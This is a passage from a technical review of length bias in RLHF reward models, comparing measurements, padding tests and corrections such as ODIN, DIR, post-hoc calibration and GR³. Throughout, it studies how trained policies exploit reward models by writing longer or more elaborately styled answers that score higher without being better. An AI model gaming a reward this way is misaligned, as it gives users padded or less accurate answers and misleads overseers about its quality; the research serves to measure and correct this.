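Fein and colleagues measured both kinds of correlation for their five reward models. The pooled figures below come from RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. For the other columns, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and averaged the correlations within each prompt. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

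| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench2 | Within prompt, AlpacaEval | Within prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

The AllenAI model looks clearly biased towards length in the first column and slightly biased against it in the second. The comparison is loose because the columns use different data and different correlation coefficients, but the gap also appears on a single set of answers. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation was 0.316 when answers to different prompts were pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

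A correction can reduce the pooled correlation without reducing the within-prompt correlation. Fein and colleagues applied a calibration method that Huang and others proposed in 2025, which estimates the effect of length across all prompts at once. It cut the average pooled correlation to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, to 0.116, and was now negative for four of the five models. Fein and colleagues' own correction, a probe inside the reward model, reduced the within-prompt correlation to 0.035.

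In the AlpacaEval column, all three Skywork-V2 models scored longer chat answers somewhat higher, though the correlations were far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. This is also relevant to Li and colleagues' chat runs, where answers doubled in length under a Skywork-V2 reward model.

Even a weak correlation between reward and length can matter when the KL penalty is tiny. Suppose lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.001. If reward keeps rising with length at a constant rate, the optimal policy at least doubles the average length once the correlation reaches about 0.003. The Skywork correlations are at least twenty times that. However, they come from a small Llama model's answers, not from Li and colleagues' policies, and longer answers may have earned more reward because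 they were better.

### Padding a correct answer

In the padding test by Fein and colleagues, the correct answer to each GSM8K problem was either concise or padded to nearly three times that length. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the answers and rewrote the correct ones to pad them. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise | Padded | Concise, corrected model | Padded, corrected model |
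|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |

Padding the correct answer raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 34 points, as the exploitation account predicts. DeBERTa would have ranked first among the five on a benchmark where the correct answer was always the padded one.

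The four newer models, by contrast, lost between 7.5 and 25 points. A policy trained against them on these problems would gain little by padding its responses.

The two right-hand columns show the effect of the probe. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, and its final layer turns those into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged $h$ over padded correct answers, subtracted its average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, $p$, is the direction in which padding moves the model's internal state. They then removed that direction before computing the score:

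$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

For example, if padding moves $h$ by 3 units along $p$, and each unit lowers the score by 0.4, the correction restores 1.2 points. The correction doesn't assume that length raises the score, so it works for bias in either direction. Four of the five gaps became much smaller, though Skywork-V2's Llama model improved only from 67.7% to 69.8%. DeBERTa lost its advantage on padded answers and had no mathematical ability to make up for it. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

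The rewriting may have changed more than length. The instructions asked for more explanation and extra context, and a small model following them could add clutter or mistakes that deserve a lower score. The within-prompt correlations give some reason to suspect this, since the newer models' scores hardly varied with length among ordinary answers to the same GSM8K question. Either the penalty begins at lengths those answers rarely reached, or the models lowered their scores for something else in the rewritten text. If the penalty begins at greater lengths, a correlation measured on a policy's early answers could not predict how the reward treats its later ones.

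Overcorrection in the training data may not fully explain the reversed preference. Yang and colleagues found that their baseline reward models for mathematics, including an ordinary one with no length correction, also gave lower scores to longer preferred answers. But they averaged over different problems, and harder problems usually need longer solutions, so the models may have been reacting to difficulty. (This is the same weakness that pooled correlations have.)

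### When the wrong answer is the more detailed one

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of test to chat, coding and safety. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with factual errors, and human annotators checked both. GPT-4o then removed the formatting from each answer to make a plain version, and summarised that to make a concise one. The concise correct answers averaged 40 tokens, the plain detailed ones 351, and the formatted ones 423.

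Each prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong answers, which make nine pairs. A pair is "easy" if the correct answer is more elaborate in style, "normal" if the styles match, and "hard" if the wrong answer is more elaborate.

In one example, a one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat that correctly mentioned quantum superposition scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this 0.18 lead over the correct answer implies only a 54% chance that the longer wrong answer is preferred. But at β = 0.04, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer wrong answer against the correct one by about 90.

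The best of nearly 40 reward models, an earlier Skywork model, picked the correct answer in 89% of easy pairs, 75% of normal pairs and 47% of hard pairs. On hard maths pairs, it was right only 28% of the time. The scores are from 2024, but *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses the benchmark. The maths result is almost the reverse of what Fein and colleagues found in later Skywork models, so the direction of the bias can change between generations of the same model family.

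The hard pairs differ in more than length. Many also differ in formatting, and a 40-token summary leaves out information that a 350-token answer includes. The benchmark also assumes that correctness should always decide the comparison. The annotators checked facts, but didn't say whether they would prefer a correct summary to a detailed answer with one mistake. Some people might choose the detailed answer, especially if the mistake were hard to notice. Low accuracy on the hard pairs is therefore strong evidence that a reward model rewards style over correctness, but weaker evidence that it mispredicts what people prefer.

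Liu, Yao and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts what happens in training by comparing policies that were trained with PPO using four reward models. Reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced policies whose win rates depended less on style. Across maths, coding and safety tasks, the correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for an older benchmark. They call the link strong, but four reward models are too few to establish that.

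### The shape of the reward curve

The tests so far compare a few lengths. Zhao and colleagues estimated the whole curve by training a small network to predict the reward from an answer's length alone. The network converts the token count into 32 features, the same way transformers encode a word's position, and outputs a predicted reward $\hat r$. Training maximizes the correlation between $\hat r$ and the actual reward. The network can learn any smooth curve, so the estimate isn't limited to a straight line.

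Reward rose almost in proportion to length for answers of up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it leveled off, and in some cases it fell slightly.

The correction then trains the reward model to keep predicting the labels while removing its correlation with this curve:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and ρ is the correlation between the reward and the small network's prediction. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so that the curve stays up to date as the reward model changes.

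A linear length penalty would be wrong on one side of the bend. Suppose each of the first 100 tokens adds 0.01 to the reward and later tokens add nothing. A 250-token answer gains 1 point from its length, but a penalty of 0.01 per token would subtract 2.5 points, so the answer would score lower than a much shorter one of equal quality.

A reward curve that flattens as responses get longer counts against the simplest exploitation account, in which reward keeps rising with length indefinitely. A similar curve would also explain why responses from Singhal and colleagues' RLCD policy stopped growing near 100 tokens, though they used a different model and dataset.

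But the bend falls within the range of the data. Preferred answers in Park and colleagues' HH data averaged 80 tokens, with a wide spread, so the reward model was trained on plenty of answers longer than 100. Zhao and colleagues plotted the curve only up to about 300 tokens. After DPO on labels from the ordinary Qwen reward model, the policy averaged 254 tokens on AlpacaEval, far beyond the bend. If the curve is flat there, the reward model's length bias can't explain all of those tokens. The AlpacaEval prompts may call for longer answers than the HH prompts, or DPO's loss may have contributed.

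The curve also pools answers across prompts, and it shows the reward, not what people prefer. The flat part is accurate if people also stop caring about length at around 100 tokens. If they still favor more detail beyond that, as GPT-4's judgments did up to about 700 words in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the reward model undervalues long answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preference may depend on length.

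### Win rates adjusted for length

Many studies use a language model to judge whether a policy's longer answers are better, but the judge may have a length bias of its own. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a widely used adjustment. For each model under test, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction, and the difference in length between the model's answer and a baseline answer. In outline,

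$$\text{log-odds of winning} = \text{model term} + \text{length term} + \text{instruction term}.$$

The adjusted win rate is the average prediction after setting the length term to zero. For example, a 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If length accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 gives an adjusted win rate of about 53%.

*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that adjusting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. Length therefore probably influenced AlpacaEval's unadjusted scores more than it influenced people's votes.

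That agreement is about ranking many models, and length can still affect the adjusted win rate when a developer changes the length of one model's answers. The regression estimates the effect of length from variation across prompts, which may differ from the effect of lengthening an answer to a given prompt. For example, suppose adding 100 tokens to every answer raises the log-odds of winning by 0.5, but the regression estimates only 0.2. A model that was level with the baseline would then get an adjusted win rate of 57% just by adding those tokens. If the regression overestimated the effect, the adjustment would penalise longer answers instead. Fein and colleagues similarly object that an adjustment learned across all examples may not hold for new prompts or for choices among answers to the same prompt.

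Longer responses also differ in content, and the regression can't separate the effect of content from that of length. A model told to be thorough may add examples and caveats. The regression will assign some of their effect on the judge to the length term, which the correction removes. The rest will stay in the model term and look like quality.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, said it was unclear whether models could still game the adjusted score. It proposed putting a word limit in the prompt instead, because the right length for an answer often depends on context the prompt leaves out. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and any answer that exceeds it loses automatically. One 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it on 49% of prompts. A word limit makes length part of the task, much as the token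 budgets did for the book summaries, but it doesn't show whether people would like the longer answers a policy writes without one.

### The human labels that would settle the question

A direct test would have people judge the trained policy's answers, grouped by length. The answers need to come from the policy because, in Park and colleagues' DPO runs, length explained much of the implicit reward on the policy's samples but little or none of it on the preference data.

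Each length band would need two kinds of pair. In the first, an editor condenses one of the policy's answers while keeping every claim, and labellers compare the two versions. If the labellers have no preference but the reward model scores the longer version clearly higher, the reward model is rewarding length itself. The second kind pairs two unedited answers to the same prompt, so that labellers can prefer the longer one for its extra content.

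Researchers could then compare the labellers' choices with the reward model's predictions. When the longer answer scores 1 point higher, labellers should prefer it 73% of the time. If they prefer it 73% of the time among 200-word answers but only 55% of the time among 800-word ones, the reward overstates the longer answer's advantage at 800 words. With 400 such pairs per length band, the standard error would be at most 2.5 percentage points, enough to detect that difference. If the predictions held in every band and for both kinds of pair, it would be hard to argue that the policy was exploiting the reward model.

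None of the studies discussed here has done all of this. Stiennon and colleagues had people judge a trained policy's own summaries, but those were shorter than 48 tokens. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgements on pairs with roughly matched content, but a language model had rewritten the answers to exaggerate one feature, and the study didn't follow a policy as its answers grew longer. Mahmoud and colleagues did, but all their judges were language models.

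## Rewards corrected for length, and what each correction costs

A human study like that would show how much of the reward for length is deserved. Researchers have corrected for length without such a study, by changing the comparisons, the reward model, its scores or the reinforcement learning. Most of these changes shorten answers, but they usually also remove some of the information the reward model used to tell good answers from bad ones.

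### Changing the comparisons

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the preference data by grouping pairs according to how much longer or shorter the winning answer was, in steps of ten tokens. If winners were 20 tokens longer more often than they were 20 tokens shorter, they discarded surplus pairs. In the balanced data, always picking the longer answer is right half the time. On WebGPT, where the longer answer had won 55.7% of pairs, balancing means discarding at least 11% of the data.

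They also tried augmentation and truncation. For augmentation, they added 25% more pairs, each ranking an answer that had originally lost above an answer to a different question. These pairs teach relevance, and length doesn't help predict which answer wins. For truncation, they dropped the pairs that an earlier reward model had been confident about and kept roughly half the data. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by its within-prompt correlation with length.

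| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Augmented | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Truncated | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 11.5 points above chance to 2.6, so the original model seems to have learned mostly length. Only augmentation lowered the correlation without lowering accuracy.

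The next table gives each policy's average response length in tokens after PPO and, in brackets, how often simulated judges preferred it to the policy trained on the original data.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Original | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Balanced | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Augmented | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
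| Truncated | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

Balancing worked best on Stack. The policy's answers were 55 tokens shorter than before training, and judges still preferred them to the standard policy's, even though the reward model had lost eight points of accuracy. The 256-token limit may have helped the balanced policy win, because nearly all of the standard policy's answers reached it and many presumably stopped mid-sentence. But the augmented policy's answers reached the same limit and won 58% of the time, so the standard reward model probably had other faults.

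On RLCD, augmentation cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy's answers lengthened from 94 tokens to 112, so a weaker correlation doesn't guarantee shorter answers.

### Writing new comparisons

Balancing can only choose among existing pairs, in which the longer answer usually has more content. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write new pairs in which length and content vary separately.

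Suppose a reward model prefers a 200-word answer, A, about descaling a kettle to an 80-word answer, B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to B's length while keeping its meaning, producing A′. If the reward model now prefers B to A′, the researchers conclude that it had preferred A because of its length, and they add a training pair in which B beats A′. GPT-4o-mini also writes A″, which is as long as A but has worse content, and the reward model learns to prefer A to A″.

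Kim and colleagues began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They generated about 945,000 rewritten pairs and used a classifier to remove the faulty rewrites. In 47% of the original pairs, more than half of the length changes reversed the reward model's choice. The final training set had about 412,000 pairs.

The method's weak point is its new labels. The researchers set aside the original labels and used a 3-billion-parameter reward model to score every pair again, so the label ranking B above A′ comes from that model rather than from a person. If people had preferred A for its content, A′ should have won.

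The corrected reward model chose between answers almost at random. On the first version of RewardBench, its average accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 48.6% before the correction and 50% for guessing. Its accuracy on the chat questions fell from 72% to 49%. On human votes where the much shorter answer had won, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, because it no longer tended to favour the longer answer.

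Yet the policy trained against it did well. The table compares policies on AlpacaEval, with Llama-2-7B-chat as the opponent and lengths presumably in characters.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, uncorrected reward | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO, corrected reward | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

The uncorrected run had not lengthened the answers, so the correction had no growth to remove and instead nearly halved the policy's original answer length. The higher win rate is hard to explain if the reward model ranked answers no better than chance. RewardBench's answers may differ too much from this policy's to show how well the reward model ranks the latter. Or a small model's long answers may ramble, so that almost any pressure to shorten them helps.

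### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

ODIN leaves the data alone and gives the reward model two output heads, one for quality, $q$, and one for length, $\ell$. Their sum has to predict the labels, while extra terms in the loss push the heads apart:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(q + \ell) + |\rho(q, \text{length})| - \rho(\ell, \text{length}).$$

(This omits the weights and another term that keeps the two heads from using the same features.) After training, developers discard $\ell$ and use $q$ alone as the reward. The length head represents the labellers' preference for longer answers separately from quality. With only one head, the reward model would have to include that preference in its quality score or fail to predict the labels.

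Discarding the length head tends to remove whatever correlates with length from the reward, including useful detail. For this reason, the uniform corrections that Bu and colleagues tested, including ODIN, lowered accuracy on WebGPT by several points. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on their own 3-billion-parameter model, its policy's answers averaged 1,026 characters and won 11.3% of comparisons, less than half the starting model's rate. After adjustment for length, they won 12.2%, still below the starting model's 17.0%. However, this was a competitor's version on a smaller base model than the original's, and the ODIN policy that Bu and colleagues trained nearly tied with ordinary RLHF.

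A correlation also measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If reward rises steeply up to 100 tokens and then levels off, as Zhao and colleagues found, a reward model can have little linear correlation with length and still depend on it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are unrelated in every way. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

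$$I(\text{preference};\, x, y_1, y_2) - \eta\, I(\text{preference};\, b),$$

where $b$ records whether the chosen answer is the longer one and η sets the strength of the correction. The left-hand term rewards predicting preferences from the text, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss serves that purpose. For the right-hand term, a small classifier looks at the difference between the reward model's internal states for the two answers and guesses which is longer. The reward model then trains to make the guess useless.

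If the longer answer wins half the time and the classifier gives the true label a probability of 80% in every pair, the average log-probability is −0.22 for the true label and −0.92 for a label taken from another pair at random. The penalty is the difference, 0.69 nats, and it falls to zero when the classifier can do no better than 50%.

The correction was mild in practice. On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.533 for an ordinary reward model to 0.468, which was the lowest of the methods compared but a reduction of only about an eighth. RM-Bench contains right and wrong answers in each style, so correctness can't explain much of the remaining correlation. Part of the reason may be that $b$ is the same for a difference of ten tokens as for a difference of a thousand. The reward could stop depending on which answer is longer when the lengths are close, and still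 be higher for very long answers.

The ordinary reward model's correlation with length is surprising, because the preferred examples in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Li, Cheng and colleagues conclude that training with the Bradley-Terry objective readily produces a preference for length even when the data doesn't favour it. However, a minority of very long rejected answers could produce that gap in the averages even if the longer answer won most pairs.

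After PPO from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DIR's policy averaged 679 tokens on Arena-Hard, compared with 754 for the baseline, and won 54.3% of comparisons against it. Its average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. About three quarters of that gain came from one trivia benchmark, where most of the other reward models also raised the score by at least 15 points. Accuracy on a reading test fell from 66.5% to 62.0%. I wouldn't read much into the average, but the shorter answers don't seem to have harmed the policy's general abilities.

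### Subtracting a length curve from the scores

It's also possible to leave the reward model as it is and adjust its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$R(x,y) = R^*(x,y) + b(|y|).$$

The method estimates $b$ by plotting the scores of many answers against their lengths and drawing a smooth curve through the points. To find the curve's height at 900 characters, for example, it fits a straight line to the answers closest to that length, with the nearest counting most. It then repeats the fit several times, giving less weight to answers whose scores are far from the curve. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

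Suppose an 1,800-character answer scores 2.4 and a 900-character answer to the same question scores 2.0. The longer answer leads by 0.4, which implies a 60% chance of being preferred. If the curve is at 1.9 for 1,800 characters and at 1.2 for 900, then the calibrated lead is

$$(2.4 - 2.0) - (1.9 - 1.2) = -0.3,$$

and the shorter answer now has a 57% chance.

This is correct only if the whole difference of 0.7 in the curve is bias. Huang and colleagues assume that it is, by assuming that answers of any two lengths have equal true rewards on average. If longer answers are better on average, the curve includes that difference in quality too, and calibration removes it. If 0.5 of the 0.7 came from better content, for example, the longer answer would deserve to win by 0.2, and calibration would pick the wrong answer.

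The method works very well by its own standard. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023. Accuracy rose for nearly all the models, and the worst loss was about one point. The largest average gain, 3.11 points, came from subtracting a fixed length penalty before calibrating.

A low correlation on a benchmark might still leave a bias that a policy can exploit. Huang and colleagues tested for this more directly. They took answers that five language models had written under normal instructions and under instructions to be detailed or concise, and measured how much the win rates varied. For eight reward models with a strong length bias, the measure of variation was 9% to 12% with calibration, compared with 12% to 38% with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. Calibration made it harder to win by asking for more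 detail, although Fein and colleagues later found that it didn't reduce the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

Huang and colleagues used only DPO to test how calibration affects trained policies. They scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts with a reward model, calibrated the scores, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one as preference data. Compared with uncalibrated scores, calibration raised length-adjusted win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and about 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. It also reduced the drop in benchmark scores that DPO caused. With one uncalibrated reward model, Gemma's average on eight standard benchmarks had fallen from 63.7 to 55.3.

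That setup used the same answers to estimate the curve and to train the policy. Under PPO or GRPO, the policy would keep producing new answers, some at lengths where the original curve has few points, so developers would need to keep re-estimating the curve during training.

### Subtracting a penalty during training

The commonest correction is simpler and takes a fixed amount off the reward for every token. In the version that Singhal and colleagues tried,

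$$R' = R + \sigma\left(1 - \frac{\text{len}(y)}{N}\right),$$

σ is a running average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch, and $N$ is close to the starting model's average length. That makes λ equal to σ/N. On RLCD, where $N$ was 50, every 50 tokens cost one standard deviation of reward.

They also tried two other changes to PPO. One replaced any answer more than 24 tokens over $N$ with another answer from the batch, so that the policy never learned from long answers. The other rescaled rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by σ. The table gives average lengths, with win rates against standard PPO in brackets.

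| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 (44%) |
| Long answers omitted | 127 (48%) | failed | failed |
| Rewards rescaled | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |

"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. The penalty did work on RLCD, where it removed 22 of the 35 tokens of growth, but judges preferred the standard policy. Singhal and colleagues take the failures as further evidence of how much PPO depends on length.

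A rough calculation supports that reading only in part. On WebGPT, the longest-of-eight figure implied that the lengths of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of about 29 tokens. With $N$ at 100, an answer one standard deviation longer loses 0.29σ to the penalty but, given the correlation of 0.72, gains 0.72 standard deviations of reward. If rewards varied as much within a prompt as across the batch, longer answers would still come out ahead and the reward should have kept rising. The penalty cancels the gain only if rewards vary less than half as much within a prompt as across the batch, which is possible, but nobody reported it.

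Rescaling the rewards shortened the answers even though the formula has no length term. Dividing every reward by σ has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the KL coefficient β by σ, so rescaling may just strengthen the KL penalty. On WebGPT, rescaling gave almost the same length and reward as tripling β.

A fixed λ also transfers poorly between reward models. A penalty of 0.001 per character takes one point off a response for every 1,000 characters added. That hardly matters if scores range over 20 points, but it decides most comparisons if they range over two. In Huang and colleagues' tests of 33 reward models, this penalty reduced the average absolute correlation with length only from 0.293 to 0.209, partly because it made some of the models favour shorter answers.

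Correcting for length can also weaken unrelated skills. In their comparison, Li, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a penalty of 0.001 per unit of length. Its accuracy was 76.0% on grade-school maths, compared with 83.9% for the baseline, and 60.4% on a coding test, compared with 70.1%. The same penalty did no harm on average when the starting model was less thoroughly trained.

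### Rescaling the reward instead

Li and colleagues, whose chat answers doubled in length under ordinary GRPO, argue that subtracting a length penalty from the reward is a flawed correction. A policy can raise $R - \lambda\,\text{len}(y)$ just by writing less, without answering better. GRPO strengthens this incentive because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards in the group.

If a policy samples eight wrong answers to a hard maths problem, four of 500 tokens and four of 1,500, they all score 0 without a length penalty, and the policy learns nothing from them. Subtracting a penalty of λ = 0.0001 per token changes the scores to −0.05 and −0.15, which GRPO rescales to advantages of +1 for the short answers and −1 for the long ones. Making λ ten times smaller leaves these advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation that GRPO divides by shrinks by the same factor. So on problems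 the policy can't solve, even a small penalty trains it strongly towards shorter wrong answers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a length penalty lowered the task reward at every λ they tried.

Their method, GR³, multiplies instead:

$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\, \text{len}(y)/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the group's answers and α sets the strength. With α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length scores 0.75, one half as long scores 0.86 and one twice as long scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so the eight wrong answers above give no incentive to be brief. Comparing each answer with its own group also allows more tokens for questions that need them.

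Multiplication works only if the reward can't be negative, because shrinking a reward of −2 to −1 would favour the longer answer. In the chat runs, Li and colleagues subtracted the score of a reference answer from each raw score and passed the result through a logistic function, which puts every reward between 0 and 1. When every answer in a group earns the top reward, their rewards differ only because of length, and any answer clearly longer than the group's average gets a negative advantage, however small α is. The researchers drop those groups from training.

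The strength of the correction, α, also has to be chosen carefully. The method uses the largest α for which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. That value was 0.33 for maths and 0.00133 for chat, so a setting from one task would be about 250 times too strong or too weak for the other. In maths, an α of 1 acted much like an ordinary length penalty, with shorter answers and smaller gains.

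The table shows the chat results. Lengths are in tokens, and the AlpacaEval scores include an adjustment for length while the Arena-Hard scores don't.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Length | AlpacaEval score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
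| | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

These are the strongest results for any correction discussed here. The Arena-Hard scores were not adjusted for length, so a judge that favoured longer answers would have helped ordinary GRPO. GR³ still did at least as well with roughly half the tokens, which is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary GRPO's answers were longer because they were better. However, this evidence comes from only one reward model and from language-model judges.

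Such a small α was surprisingly effective at limiting length. In the chat runs, an answer twice the average length receives only about 0.13% less reward than one of average length. The logistic function may explain why this was enough. When an answer scores the same as the reference, one more point of raw score raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, and the length factor is negligible. When the answer is already 6 points ahead, one more point adds only 0.0016, while doubling the length lowers the reward by about 0.0013. If scores got that far ahead of the reference, length would begin to matter only late in training. Answer lengths did rise at first and fall later, as this explanation would predict.

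### Penalties that apply to wrong answers too

Where a program checks the answer, developers can get much of the same benefit by penalising only correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) writes the usual version as

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda\,\text{len}(y) & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and warns that simply mixing a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance. One reason it gives is a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem. A hard problem may need 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and a fixed charge per token makes its solution worth less than the solution to an easy one.

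*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a severe loss of accuracy on hard benchmarks such as AIME when every reasoning step is penalised equally. The paper's alternative puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. With this method, reasoning averaged 3,486 tokens, compared with 4,676 for an evenly spread penalty, at the same accuracy of 53.4%.

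A length penalty can lower accuracy even when it applies only to correct answers. Li and colleagues tested such a penalty, measuring length in standard deviations from the group's average. When a model is confident, its answers to an easy question are almost the same length, so an answer only a few tokens longer can be several standard deviations above average and lose a lot of reward. On the mostly easy MATH500 problems, accuracy was 60.5% or 76.0%, depending on the strength of the penalty, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. On AIME, where answers vary more in length, accuracy hardly changed.

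*Learning When to Stop* (2025) went further and centred the length penalty on zero among the correct answers, so that the group's total reward could rise only if accuracy did. The model still became less accurate as its reasoning got shorter. This makes sense because the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the others in its group, so a long correct answer can still be penalised relative to a shorter one when the group's total is unchanged.

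One clear exception is *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025). It applied a penalty to all answers on Flawed Fictions, a yes-or-no task, and both accuracy and efficiency improved. The paper suggests that a penalty may suit a binary judgement but be harder to balance in long-form writing. Most chat answers are closer to long-form writing, and there is usually no checker to determine which are correct. In their chat runs, Li and colleagues used a reward threshold instead, applying the penalty only to answers that passed it. Every threshold they tried led to a lower reward than ordinary GRPO and shorter answers than the starting model's.

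Leaving length uncontrolled also has drawbacks. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trained a model on general tasks. Without a length penalty, the model's answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both grew moderately.

### Length terms in developers' own recipes

Developers have built length terms into their reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues list the formulas from two 2025 recipes: the one Moonshot AI used for its Kimi k1.5 model, and DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University.

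Kimi k1.5's length term compares each answer with the shortest and longest in its group. If the lengths run from 400 to 1,000 tokens, a correct answer gains 0.5 at 400 tokens, gains nothing at 700 and loses 0.5 at 1,000. A wrong answer never gains anything, but it also loses 0.5 at 1,000 tokens. Wrong answers therefore still do better by being short, an incentive that GR³ avoids. When Li and colleagues tried this term in their setup, training collapsed. Moonshot AI presumably didn't have that problem with its own model, so the collapse may depend on how strong the term is or when it applies.

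DAPO uses a more limited penalty, which applies only when an answer is close to the maximum length and then grows steadily to 1. With a maximum of 4,000 tokens and a buffer of 1,000, the penalty starts at 3,000 tokens, so a 2,900-token answer loses nothing and a 3,500-token answer loses 0.5. This discourages answers that run into the limit, but a chat answer could still double from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens without losing any reward.

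Both recipes are mainly for reasoning problems with checkable answers. For chat, some developers have worked on the reward model instead. DIR came from Alibaba's Qwen application team. The Skywork developers curated their comparisons to reduce the preference for length, but Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

### Costs and tests compared

The table lists the corrections, the main cost of each and the kind of training that researchers used to test a policy against it.

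| Correction | Main cost or weakness | Tests on a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced comparisons | WebGPT accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% | PPO, with results for Stack and RLCD only |
| Counterfactual pairs | Labels come from a weak reward model, and chat accuracy fell from 72% to 49% | PPO |
| ODIN | Useful detail can leave with the length head | PPO |
| DIR | About seven eighths of the correlation remained | PPO and DPO |
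| Post-hoc calibration | Removes any credit that longer answers deserve on average | DPO only |
| Subtracted penalty | Training failed on two of three datasets, and the third policy lost to standard PPO | PPO |
| GR³ | Needs non-negative rewards and a different strength for each kind of task | GRPO |

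## How a length correction can push drift onto other features

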